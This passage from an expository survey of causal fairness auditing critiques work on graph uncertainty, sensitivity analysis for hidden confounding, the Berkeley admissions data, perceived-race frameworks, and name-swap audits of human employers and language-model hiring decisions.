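| none | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| A comes before both features | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
| no arrow from A to X₂ | 0.187 | 0 to 0.644 |
| no arrow from A to X₁ | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |

The simulation assigns A at random, so A has no causes and the second row has the right constraint. The danger is in the last row, where an auditor might mistake a narrow interval close to zero for strong evidence of fairness. The interval measures only how much the result varies across the permitted graphs. If a false constraint makes all of these graphs wrong in the same way, the interval narrows around a wrong result.

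Their COMPAS audit raises a similar doubt. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending and required race, age and sex to precede the other variables. For one classifier, changing race from Caucasian to African-American switched 28.8% of the negative predictions, with an interval of 0.288 to 0.288. The method assumes no hidden variables, so under this constraint it treats any association between race and criminal record that age and sex do not explain as an effect of race. Rho and colleagues, who allowed hidden common causes, found no such effect on COMPAS scores from the same county. The two studies audited different predictors, but much of the difference in their findings probably comes from the graphs.

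A designer can instead design for the worst-case graph, as Chikahara (2026) does in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* for a criterion called interventional fairness. This group-level criterion requires the distribution of predictions across the population to stay the same when A changes. Unlike counterfactual fairness, it does not condition on an individual's features.

The method works with groups of related variables, because a graph with fewer nodes requires fewer statistical tests and so accumulates fewer errors. When the data don't determine an arrow's direction, the method lists every set of variables the designer might need to adjust for and penalises the predictor for the largest unfairness under any of them. In the original lending example, the effect of religion is 15 points if region is a cause of religion and 27 if it is not. The penalty would apply to the 27-point effect, so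 a designer who reduced it to zero would not need to know which way the arrow points.

On simulated data with 45 variables, the method cut measured unfairness from 0.081 to 0.020, where zero means identical distributions, but prediction error rose from 0.554 to 0.669. On the Adult dataset, it cut unfairness from 0.030 to 0.014. Two methods that used graphs of individual variables each reached 0.015 there, so grouping variables reduced unfairness only slightly more, with somewhat better accuracy. The Adult figures depend on a graph taken from earlier research, since nobody knows the true one. Chikahara assumes that no two features share a hidden cause, so the "worst case" covers only arrows between recorded variables.

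### An automated audit

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents FairMind, a tool that applies the standard fairness model with little human effort. The user uploads a dataset and identifies the protected attribute, outcome, confounders and mediators. The tool calculates the effects with the formulas above, and a language model turns the numbers into a written report. FairMind assumes no hidden confounding beyond the link between A and the confounders.

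Berarducci and colleagues demonstrate the tool twice on a revised version of the Adult dataset, each time asking how much more likely women are than men to have a low income.

| Confounders | Mediators | Gap | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| education | working hours | about 19 points | direct effect of about 16 points |
| relationship, native country | working hours, occupation | 17.4 points | spurious effect of 16.8 points |

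They conclude from the second analysis that there is "no substantial discrimination", because the total effect of sex is only 0.5 points. Nearly all of the spurious effect comes from the relationship variable, which describes a person's position in their household.

This conclusion is not credible. A person's household position cannot have caused their sex, but sex may well affect household position, so the relationship variable is more plausibly a mediator. Valério and colleagues placed it after sex in their own analysis of Adult and found, with high confidence, that their classifiers were unfair to women.

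The relationship variable also includes the values "husband" and "wife", so adjusting for it means comparing male husbands with female husbands, of whom there are almost none. FairMind fills such gaps by smoothing, which adds one imaginary record for each possible value. For a combination that never occurs, this sets the chance of a low income at 50% regardless of the data. The smoothing may also explain why the raw gap differs between the two analyses, even though it should not depend on how the user classifies the other variables.

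The language model cannot catch such errors, because its instructions restrict it to the numbers it receives. Berarducci and colleagues suggest that a future version could use a discovery algorithm to separate confounders from mediators. But in the heart failure study, the algorithm and the expert disagreed most on that step.

### What the Berkeley data can refute

The Berkeley admissions data show that few of the assumptions in a causal graph have consequences an auditor can check. In 1973 the university admitted 44.2% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants. Within departments, the difference largely vanished, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Bickel and colleagues concluded in 1975 that the admissions committees had not discriminated.

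Bhadane and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on the graph. Let A be sex, D the department and Y the decision, with arrows A → D → Y and possibly A → Y. If nothing hidden affects both department and decision, then without a direct effect of sex on the decision, men and women would have equal admission rates within each department. Unequal rates would therefore prove discrimination under this graph, though discrimination could also exist when rates are equal, since opposite effects on different applicants can cancel.

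The statistician William Kruskal objected at the time that a hidden factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both department and decision. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a department. All the women have strong technical training, but only half the men do. The department admits 60% of the trained men, 20% of the untrained men and 40% of the women. It admits 40 people of each sex, so the rates are equal, but a trained woman's chance is 20 percentage points lower than a trained man's.

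Once the graph allows such a factor, fairness has a much weaker testable consequence. If sex has no direct effect, then for every department d

P(D = d, Y = 1 | woman) + P(D = d, Y = 0 | man) ≤ 1

and the same holds with the sexes exchanged. The reasoning is that each applicant either would or would not get into department d, whatever their sex. The women who applied there and got in all belong to the type that would be admitted. The men who applied there and were turned away all belong to the other type. If sex shares no cause with these types, each type is equally common among men and women, so the two shares cannot add up to more than 100%.

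Bhadane and colleagues checked these inequalities on the six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and none violated the inequalities. They conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these records.

No pattern of decisions could have violated the inequalities. The left side cannot exceed the share of women who chose department d plus the share of men who did, and in these data that total is at most about 45% for any department. The university could have rejected every woman and admitted every man, and the inequalities would still hold. A hidden factor could in principle explain even that, if each woman chose a department that would have rejected her even if she were a man. This explanation is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how strong hidden factors can be.

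| Assumption | Can the Berkeley records refute it? |
|---|---|
| no direct effect of sex and no hidden factor | yes, if admission rates differ within a department |
| no hidden factor, but perhaps a direct effect | no, any records fit |
| no direct effect, but perhaps a hidden factor | no, because the shares choosing each department are too small |
| the decision does not affect the choice of department | no, but the order of events establishes it |

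The assumed graph matters even more in a second dataset that Bhadane and colleagues analyse, which covers 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university. The distinction cum laude went to 6.57% of men and 3.68% of women, and the difference remained within academic fields. This is evidence of unfairness if there are no hidden factors, but if a hidden factor affects both field and distinction, fairness is again undecidable. The inequalities are of almost no use here either, because so few students receive the distinction that a violation would require a single field to attract more than 93% of the men or of the women.

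The Berkeley decisions violate counterfactual fairness in its basic form whether or not the graph includes a hidden factor that affects both department and decision. Such a factor does not confound sex, so the overall gap in admission rates is still an effect of sex, provided that sex shares no cause with the other variables and selection has not distorted the records. This leaves open whether women were admitted at a lower rate because of the departments they chose or because of the committees' decisions, which is what the university's critics wanted to know.

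## Measuring how much hidden confounding a fairness finding can withstand

An auditor who cannot rule out hidden confounding can use sensitivity analysis to work out how much of it would change a finding. The auditor assumes a hidden common cause of a certain strength, recalculates the finding, and repeats this with stronger causes until the conclusion changes. Someone who knows the field then judges whether a cause that strong is plausible. The approach dates to at least the 1950s, when Jerome Cornfield and others used it to examine the link between smoking and lung cancer.

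Take the invented country where 62% of people with A = 1 and 38% of people with A = 0 have high incomes. Suppose the auditor has no record of region but suspects that something like it exists. By the bias formula given earlier, a hidden cause that people either have or lack adds its effect on income, multiplied by the difference between the two groups' shares of people who have it. Subtracting this from the 24-point gap leaves the effect of religion:

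| Effect of the hidden cause on income | Shares differ by 20 points | Shares differ by 40 points | Shares differ by 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 40 points | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 60 points | 12 | 0 | −12 |

The conclusion that religion raises incomes holds in the upper left of the table and fails in the lower right. In this country, region raises incomes by 40 points and the shares differ by 60, so religion has no effect. The auditor cannot tell from the records on religion and income which cell is correct. The auditor must always assume the strength of the hidden cause, and the data then determine the rest.

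### Hidden causes that features share

Kilbertus and colleagues applied this idea to counterfactual fairness in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. Their 2019 method compares two models. Model A is the designer's guess and has no hidden confounding. (Its name has nothing to do with the protected attribute.) Model B has the same arrows but lets hidden causes link the features. In their law school example, race affects both undergraduate grades and LSAT scores, and grades affect LSAT scores. The method has five steps:

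1. Fit Model A and train a predictor of first-year grades on its residuals.
2. Fit Model B with the correlation between the two residuals fixed at a chosen value.
3. Use Model B to calculate the grades and test score each student would have had if their race had been different.
4. Apply Model A's equations to these counterfactual scores to get new residuals, and make a new prediction from them.
5. Average the squared difference between each student's original and new predictions.

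If Model A is correct, the new residuals equal the old ones and the average is zero. An average of 0.04 would mean that predictions typically shift by about 0.2 grade points. The designer can plot the average against the correlation, or choose an unacceptable average and find the smallest correlation that produces it.

With two features, the worst case always occurs at the highest correlation the designer allows. With more features, setting every correlation to that limit may be impossible. For example, two features that are uncorrelated with each other cannot both have a correlation of 0.8 with a third. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore use an optimisation algorithm to search for the combination of correlations that causes the most unfairness.

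On the law school data, unfairness rose noticeably as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, stayed fairly level between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Negative correlations caused less unfairness than positive ones. The researchers suspect that a small error in the form of the model caused the first rise and that numerical instability caused the second.

The second example uses the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The predictor estimates employees' overall health from their satisfaction with their job, their manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute. Hidden causes could link all three kinds of satisfaction. The curve has much the same shape as in the first example.

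There is a reason to expect low sensitivity in both examples. Both graphs have an arrow from race to every feature and assume that nothing confounds race. In a linear model of this kind, hidden causes shared by features cannot make the predictor unfair. The earlier example of sex, schooling and income shows why. With the analyst's distorted coefficients, the income residual is

X₂ − 1.5X₁ + 0.5A

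Raising A by one unit raises schooling (X₁) and income (X₂) by one unit each, so the residual changes by 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0. The predictor is therefore still fair even though the equation is wrong. It became unfair earlier only when the analyst left out the arrow from sex to income, and the analyst could have detected that mistake from the data, because income still varies with sex among people with the same schooling. The unfairness in the two studies must therefore have other sources, such as the curved relationships the researchers allowed in their equations.

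A more serious limit is that the method varies only the correlations between features. It never adds a hidden cause of race, so it cannot test the assumption that race shares no cause with grades. In the religion example, income is the only feature, which leaves no correlation to vary. An auditor using the method would find no sensitivity to hidden confounding, even though region accounts for the whole 24-point gap.

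Kilbertus and colleagues also report that two ordinary predictors, one with access to race and one without, were less fair than their own predictor at every correlation they tried. But they scored their own predictor by comparing each person's actual and counterfactual predictions, and the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from those of the fair predictor. By the second measure, a predictor that added half a point to everyone's fair prediction would score 0.25, although it would be perfectly fair. The comparison therefore does not show that the ordinary predictors were more sensitive to a change of race.

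Kilbertus (2021) presents the same method in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* and acknowledges that it covers one type of hidden confounding and assumes a particular form for the equations.

### Hidden causes of the protected attribute

Schröder and colleagues addressed the missing case in 2023. Working with the standard fairness model, they limit the strength of A's hidden common causes with a parameter called Γ (gamma). When A has two values, the limit is

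1/Γ ≤ (odds of A = 1 given z and h) / (odds of A = 1 given z) ≤ Γ

where z stands for a person's recorded confounders and h for the hidden variable. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. In the religion example, the odds of A = 1 are 1 to 1 overall, 4 to 1 in the north and 1 to 4 in the south, so a Γ of 4 is just large enough to allow for region.

If Γ = 1.5, no hidden type of person is more than 1.5 times as common among people with A = 0 as among people with A = 1. Among people with A = 1, 38% have low incomes and 62% have high incomes. If people with A = 0 had A set to 1, at most 38% × 1.5 = 57% of them would have low incomes, so at least 43% would have high incomes. The average of 43% and 62% is 52.5%, so at least that share of the whole population would have high incomes with A = 1. The same reasoning gives at most 47.5% with A = 0, so the effect is at least 5 percentage points.

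| Γ | Possible effect of religion on income (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24 |
| 1.2 | 16 to 30 |
| 1.5 | 5 to 37 |
| 1.63 | 0 to 39 |
| 2 | −7 to 43 |
| 4 | −22.5 to 52.5 |

The conclusion changes at Γ = 0.62/0.38, or about 1.63. This is much less than 4 because Γ limits only the link between the hidden cause and A. The calculation allows for a hidden cause that completely determines income, whereas region changes the chance of a high income by only 40 percentage points. Ranges based on Γ are therefore conservative.

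Schröder and colleagues extend this calculation to the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The direct and indirect effects are harder to bound because they involve the outcome when A has one value but the mediators take the values they would have if A had another. Schröder and colleagues rewrite each effect as a sum of terms that each involve one intervention, then bound the terms that the data do not determine. One Γ covers hidden causes that A shares with the mediators, and another covers those it shares with the outcome. Hidden causes that A shares only with the recorded confounders need no parameter, because the effects are still identifiable.

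They also train a predictor to be accurate while keeping the worst case for each effect below a threshold. They tested it on simulated data with a hidden cause of A and the outcome:

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| robust | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

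The robust predictor clearly improves on the standard one. Its advantage over the predictor in the second row is less certain, because that predictor's direct effect had a standard deviation of 0.05 over five training runs.

Some of the robust predictor's fairness may also come from predicting badly, since the protected attribute has no effect on a predictor that gives everyone the same score. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a predictor ranks people, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the simulation above, AUC was 0.82 for the standard predictor and 0.76 for the robust one. At the next "confounding level", the robust predictor's AUC was only 0.52, compared with 0.80 for the predictor that ignored hidden confounding.

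The simulation's confounding level is also misleading. It sets the average of the hidden variable, but the strength of confounding depends on how much that variable varies between people, and its variance is only e⁻⁴ (about 0.018) at every level. Raising the level therefore makes A = 1 and Y = 1 rarer without strengthening the confounding. The experiments show that training can narrow the calculated ranges, but they are weak evidence that it protects against strong hidden confounding.

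Schröder and colleagues also predicted the sentences of drug offenders in a survey of American prison inmates, limiting the data to sentences of up to a year. The standard model predicted much longer sentences for non-white than for white offenders, and the robust model predicted similar ones. This result cannot confirm that the bounds or the predictions are accurate, because the true effect of race in the survey depends on hidden variables, whereas in a simulation the researchers know it from the equations they wrote. A model that predicted the same sentence for everyone would also produce similar sentences for the two groups. The robust model's mean squared error was about 50% larger than the standard model's, but increasing Γ from 1 to 4 added little, which suggests that most of the extra error came from requiring fairness at all.

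None of these results bounds counterfactual fairness itself. Schröder and colleagues distinguish it from their own measures partly by ancestral closure, which they too interpret as a measurement requirement. More importantly, counterfactual fairness is usually not identifiable even when Γ = 1, as the lending example showed.

### Auditing who received a treatment

An audit that avoids counterfactuals about race can still face hidden confounding. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, examined who received Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug. They wanted to compare treatment rates between racial groups among patients who would have died without the drug. Nobody can identify these patients directly, because the records do not show what would have happened to treated patients without the drug. Doctors may also have based treatment decisions on factors missing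 from the records, such as signs of illness or a patient's finances.

Their solution uses records from before the drug was available. These records show the risk of death without the drug for patients with given features, and later records show how often doctors treated such patients. The method assumes that this untreated risk did not change when the drug arrived, and that the patients who would die untreated had the same mix of recorded features in both periods.

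Sometimes this is informative without any limit on hidden confounding. If 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50, at least 40 of the treated patients must be among the 90. But few COVID-19 outpatients die, so the Paxlovid records alone give no useful range. Byun and colleagues therefore introduce a parameter γ, which limits how much a patient's unrecorded need can affect treatment:

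1/γ ≤ P(treated | would survive untreated, x) / P(treated | would die untreated, x) ≤ γ

When deaths are rare, the treatment rate among patients who would die lies roughly between the overall rate divided by γ and the overall rate multiplied by γ. Suppose doctors treat 10% of one group and 12% of another with the same recorded features. With γ = 1.05, the ranges are 9.5% to 10.5% and 11.4% to 12.6%, so patients in the second group who need treatment are more likely to receive it. With γ = 1.1, the ranges overlap, so the data no longer establish this difference between the groups.

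Byun and colleagues analysed eligible outpatients who had tested positive, using national records on 18.4 million patients from 76 centres. They found that Black patients who would have died untreated received Paxlovid less often than comparable White and Asian patients. The finding holds for any γ up to 1.11 in the comparison with White patients and up to 1.21 in the comparison with Asian patients.

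To interpret these numbers, they left diabetes out of the recorded features and measured how much this changed each patient's predicted chance of treatment. For every patient they tested, the change was within the bound set by a value of 1.09. They conclude that the disparities are real unless some hidden factor influences treatment more than diabetes does.

That is reasonable for a single factor, but several may act together. Two hidden factors as strong as diabetes could change the chance of treatment by a factor of 1.09 × 1.09 = 1.19, which is enough to undermine the comparison with White patients but not the one with Asian patients. Doctors may also give diabetes less weight than something the file omits, such as how ill a patient looked.

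The audit compares the treatment of actual groups, so the relevant hidden variables are those linking treatment to the risk of death. It does not require observing the causes of race, because it never changes a patient's race.

### Small errors in the data

In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes and colleagues applied sensitivity analysis in 2024 to ordinary group measures, such as demographic parity and equalized odds. The auditor in their setting sees only each person's group, outcome and prediction. They considered three problems:

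- **Proxy labels.** The recorded outcome differs from the one that matters. For example, a performance review may be a biased measure of an employee's work. The parameter is the share of wrong labels.
- **Selection.** Some of the population is missing, and the parameter is the missing share.
- **Other policies.** The organisation influences the outcome by other means, as when a bank's interest rates affect who repays. The parameter is the policy's average effect on the outcome.

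All 14 datasets they reviewed had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. For each parameter value, their software finds the largest unfairness possible under any causal model that fits the data and the assumed graph.

In one example, a predictor was trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult dataset. With at most 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, its worst-case unfairness reached the measure's maximum. Such small errors can have a large effect because equalized odds depends on error rates in small subgroups. If women with high incomes made up 4% of the records, 5% wrong labels could affect every one of them. The worst case assumes that all the errors fall where they do the most harm, so the real unfairness could be far smaller.

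Fawkes and colleagues then trained three kinds of classifier on the 14 datasets. On average, demographic parity was the most robust measure. It does not use the outcome, so wrong labels cannot change it. Measures that compare the outcomes of people who received the same prediction were the most fragile. Robustness alone is not a good reason to choose demographic parity, since a measure can be robust because it leaves out something important.

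Fawkes and colleagues also show how a convenient assumption can create false confidence. COMPAS data record only reported reoffending, so some people counted as law-abiding may have reoffended without being caught. If the chance of being caught does not depend on a person's other features, such as where they live, the predictor's false negative rate is the same however many offences go undetected. Without that assumption, the rate could lie anywhere in a range. They recommend starting with few assumptions and adding others one at a time, so that the analyst can see which ones produce the result.

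### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies set no limit on hidden confounding, including the analyses of COMPAS scores by Rho and colleagues and of Berkeley admissions by Bhadane and colleagues.

Kareem and Çeliktaş's proposed credit audit instead adds a hidden variable with two values to the model, sets its confounding strength to 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and recalculates the share of people whose decision changes along disallowed paths. In their simulation of direct discrimination against women, the lower confidence limit was still about 0.21 at the greatest strength, above the compliance threshold of 0.05. On the German Credit data, the estimate was 0.204 with no hidden confounding, and the lower limit never fell below 0.172.

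Publishing the whole grid is better than reporting one number, but these results are hard to interpret. Kareem and Çeliktaş do not compare the strengths with any recorded variable, so a reader cannot tell whether a strength of 1.5 is large. The grid also stops before the conclusion changes, and it does not protect against a wrong graph, such as the one with the missing arrow described earlier. The German Credit result is also doubtful because that dataset records sex unreliably.

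*Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) speeds up these calculations with a neural network trained in advance, so an analyst need not solve a new optimisation problem for every dataset. Its framework covers several definitions of Γ, including the odds limit above. Faster calculation makes it practical to report results for many values of Γ, but the analyst still has to decide which values are plausible.

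*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how organisations use fragile findings. An analyst may find no path from a protected attribute to an outcome under one graph and one set of recorded variables, but a manager may later be told simply that the attribute has no effect. The paper proposes a Causal Card that records the assumptions and omissions behind a finding and whether it holds under other models. Zanna and colleagues also want auditors to accept "indeterminate" as a legitimate result. In their demonstration on the Adult dataset, three discovery algorithms disagreed about which paths relevant to fairness existed. The card would be a natural place to report how strong hidden confounding must be for a finding to fail.

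### Choosing a plausible strength

Researchers disagree about whether a sensitivity parameter needs a real-world meaning. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) describes both positions. One is that it matters that the basic model may be wrong, whatever the specific reason. The economist James Heckman argued in 2000 that sensitivity analyses would have more influence if economists could interpret their parameters. Heckman's position is more useful for a fairness audit, because a court or regulator has to decide whether a particular amount of hidden confounding is believable.

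Analysts usually interpret the parameter by comparing it with a recorded variable, as Byun and colleagues did with diabetes. The analyst temporarily treats that variable as hidden and measures how strong a confounder it would have been. Schröder and colleagues suggest that experts may be able to say that hidden confounding is no stronger than a recorded variable, or some multiple of it. If experts cannot agree on a limit, the analyst can raise Γ until the range includes zero and report that value, below which the direction of the effect is certain even if its size is not.

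This comparison works only if the hidden variable resembles the recorded ones. In the COMPAS data, confounding through age and sex amounted to only 2.6 percentage points, so an auditor who used those two variables as a benchmark would allow for very little hidden confounding. But childhood poverty and neighbourhood could be much more closely tied to race than age or sex is.

The ancestors of a protected attribute are especially likely to exceed such a benchmark. In the earlier example, 95% of children have the same race as their mother, and half the population belongs to each group. Knowing the mother's race therefore changes the odds of a person's race from even to 19 to 1, so Γ would have to be 19. With the income figures above, that gives a range of −35 to 60 points, almost as wide as the range with no limit.

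Yet, as the credit score example showed, the mother's race can cause no bias once the auditor adjusts for family wealth. Γ measures only the connection with A, so it cannot distinguish this harmless ancestor from a harmful one. For ancestors, two parameters are more informative, as in the first table of this section. One describes the link with the protected attribute and the other describes the effect on the outcome, but the auditor then has to justify two values instead of one.

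A large enough Γ makes almost any finding of discrimination inconclusive, so a lender accused of discrimination has reason to argue for a high value and its accusers for a low one. An auditor can reduce this problem by stating, before calculating the result, which benchmark variable they will use and what multiple of its strength they will allow for.

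## Audits that ask about perceived attributes or altered inputs

An auditor who does not know how strong the hidden causes of A are can ask a question for which most of those causes do not matter. In a counterfactual fairness analysis, changing an applicant's race or religion also changes everything it would have affected. An auditor can instead change only what a loan officer believes about the applicant, or only the name on the application. The applicant's history up to that point stays the same, so the auditor does not have to model what caused A.

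### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceptions of traits such as race instead of the traits themselves. The effect of interest is how a particular decision would change if the decision-maker perceived the person's race differently. Everything that happened before the first perception counts as fixed. Even if an applicant went to a poor school because of her race, her schooling came before the loan officer opened her file, so the auditor may compare her with applicants who have the same schooling. In a counterfactual fairness analysis, that comparison would remove part of the effect of race.

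*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* applies the same timing to prosecutors, who perceive a suspect's race only after the police have made an arrest. Even if the arrests were discriminatory, a researcher can study the charging decisions, provided that

Y(a) is independent of A given X and S = 1

Here A is race as the prosecutor perceives it, Y(a) is the charging decision under perception a, X is the recorded content of the case file, and S = 1 for people who were arrested. The condition fails if prosecutors rely on information that the researcher lacks and that differs between racial groups among otherwise similar cases. The paper's example is witness statements that are missing from the researcher's files and are more often available when the suspect is white.

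This analysis can omit most ancestors of A. In the earlier lending example, region of birth affected religion and income, but the lender used only income and religion. Comparing applicants with the same income gives the correct direct effect of religion, 10 points, even if nobody recorded region. When the lender also favoured northerners, the same comparison gave 20 points. A hidden ancestor of A causes bias only if it also affects the decision by a route that the recorded variables do not block.

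Other hidden variables can also bias an audit. Suppose employers hold back people with A = 0, so that those who still reach a high income are unusually talented. If a lender notices talent in an interview but the records omit it, comparing applicants with equal incomes will understate the lender's discrimination against people with A = 0.

In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner warns that the approach works only if we are willing to "exonerate the decision maker" for whatever happened earlier. He writes that the law typically does not hold an employer responsible for other people's discrimination, even if that discrimination left some applicants with less education. He contrasts this with a university that gives women's sports teams less money because female students show less interest in sport. If earlier stereotyping shaped those interests and the university has a duty to counteract it, we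 cannot take those interests as given in a fair comparison.

The approach also needs an identifiable decision-maker. In *Causation and Manipulation, V*, Greiner (2006) accepts a jury or a single firm as one, but not "the set of all employers in the United States", because there is no single moment at which all of them perceive someone's race. An auditor could use the approach to study one lender's officers, but not the effect of race on borrowing across a country.

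### Swapping the name on a file

Researchers can avoid missing information by writing the files themselves. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names that were much more common among Black babies than White babies, or the reverse. They dropped names such as Jerome, which many people in a Chicago survey did not associate with the expected race. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and one résumé in each pair, chosen at random, had a Black name.

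Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White names and 6.45% of applicants with Black names. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate by 2.3 percentage points for White names but by only 0.5 points for Black names, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Names in this experiment have no cause except the researchers' random draw, so nothing confounds their effect on callbacks. But the experiment measures callbacks, not job offers, and some employers may not have noticed the names. Bertrand and Mullainathan also point out that the results may not represent Black applicants whose names are less distinctive.

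Auditors of language models can also submit the same file twice. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real job postings, and the two applicants in each pair differed only in name. The names came from the 2004 experiment and a later one.

| Model | White rate minus Black rate (points) | Pairs with different decisions |
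|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 2.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one that significantly favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results are not significant after correction for multiple tests. The other four showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, based on only one model from the older generation.

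The auditor sees the decision on the same file under both names, so the last column of the table contains information that records of human decisions cannot provide. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 953 pairs succeeded only under the White name and 443 only under the Black name, and these opposite changes partly cancel in the average. Some of the changes may be due to the particular names rather than race, since replacing one White name with another could also change a decision.

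Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable demographic differences. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, asking for ratings, rankings or yes-or-no decisions on invented job applications, credit applications and emergency patients. In the main tests, only the names varied. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups was significant after correction. The callback gap in hiring was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

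The evidence on lending is weaker. It rests on 12 credit files, and the ranking test could not rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study reported for charitable aid.

Applicants whose files were listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings. This was roughly twice the largest demographic effect, but there is not enough evidence to conclude that the order effect was larger. When four copies of one application appeared side by side under different names, the models always ranked them equally. They also did so when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so these ties are not evidence about race in particular.

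One of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks was also confounded. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring files, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 rating points. But the Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the comparison group. Comparing names on the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01. Random or balanced assignment prevents this kind of confounding only if the balance also holds in every subset the auditor analyses.

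A name swap also leaves every other clue to a person's demographic group in place. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, cites studies in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone and in which the prose of anonymised résumés revealed applicants' demographic groups. A model could therefore treat an applicant differently because of her writing style, and a test that changed only her name would miss it.

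### What else a name signals

Random assignment establishes that the name caused the gap in callbacks, but not that race did. Parents' race and class both influence the names they choose, so the names in the audit still reflect the circumstances of earlier generations.

Suppose a lender approves 6 percentage points fewer applicants with Black names than with White names. Loan officers take 60% of the Black names and 30% of the White names to belong to someone from a poor family, and this belief lowers the chance of approval by 10 points whatever the person's race. Class then accounts for

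10 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 3 points

and only the other 3 points are an effect of perceived race with perceived class held equal. This is the bias formula for a hidden common cause, with the impression of class in the place of the hidden variable.

There is good evidence that names create such impressions. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) draws on 151,899 judgements of 1,000 names from 11,530 people. On average, respondents placed White names between middle and upper class and Black names between working and middle class, with Hispanic names slightly lower. The difference between Black and White names persisted when respondents learned the person's education, but was much smaller for Ivy League graduates. Loan files usually state income, which probably weakens the class signal without removing it.

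It is less clear how much these impressions change decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this by comparing names within each race and sex. If employers were reacting to class, names common among the children of better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks. The correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four groups, though never statistically significant. This is some evidence against a large class effect, but each male name appeared on only about 70 résumés, and birth records may not match what employers imagine. *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* (Butler and Homola) examines the same question in an audit with many more names. Crabtree and colleagues cite it as evidence that class signals did not influence the people in the experiment.

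Choosing names that signal race clearly can make the class problem worse. Gaddis (2017) found that people are less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black names than DaShawn and Tanisha. Highly educated Black mothers choose Jalen and Nia more often, so an auditor who keeps only the names most recognisable as Black will tend to discard names from better-educated families.

Names also signal age. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, asked 830 people about 228 names, and the average perceived age ranged from 16 for Cayden to 67 for Deloris. Respondents perceived the Black names from the 2004 experiment as significantly younger than the White ones. Employers' age preferences could therefore produce part of a racial gap if they favor older applicants, or hide part of it if they favor younger ones. The names were only weak signals of class, which Johfre measured by asking about parents'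 education.

A name can also suggest that someone is a migrant. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of 336 first names on 26 characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. Vohra and Ravikiran took the names for their audit from this database and note that its ratings include how foreign a name seems. They also acknowledge that their audit cannot separate race from class.

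An auditor can state the attribute outright instead of using names, but the result may still depend on the rest of the text. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied both the applicant's demographic label and the wording of the job advertisement. Some models favoured non-White candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, and some penalised them when it emphasised cultural fit.

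In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether an auditor should remove the class signal. If perceiving someone as Black includes forming beliefs about their class, the full effect of perceived race in the lending example is 6 points, and adjusting for class removes half of it. An auditor might still report 3 points, on the view that treating poor applicants differently is not racial discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the auditor must defend this choice with an account of what race is and what fair treatment requires. The dispute over whether wealth is part of race therefore applies to perceived race as well as actual race.

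### Tracing a different result back to a different past

An analyst can also keep every equation in the model and suppose that the background variables had been different. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives a general method for this backtracking approach. Pearl's procedure instead keeps the background variables and replaces the equation for A.

Their example, with the letters changed, shows why A's causes then matter. Let C be a cause of A that also affects the outcome:

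C = U_C

A = C + U_A

Y = C + A + U_Y

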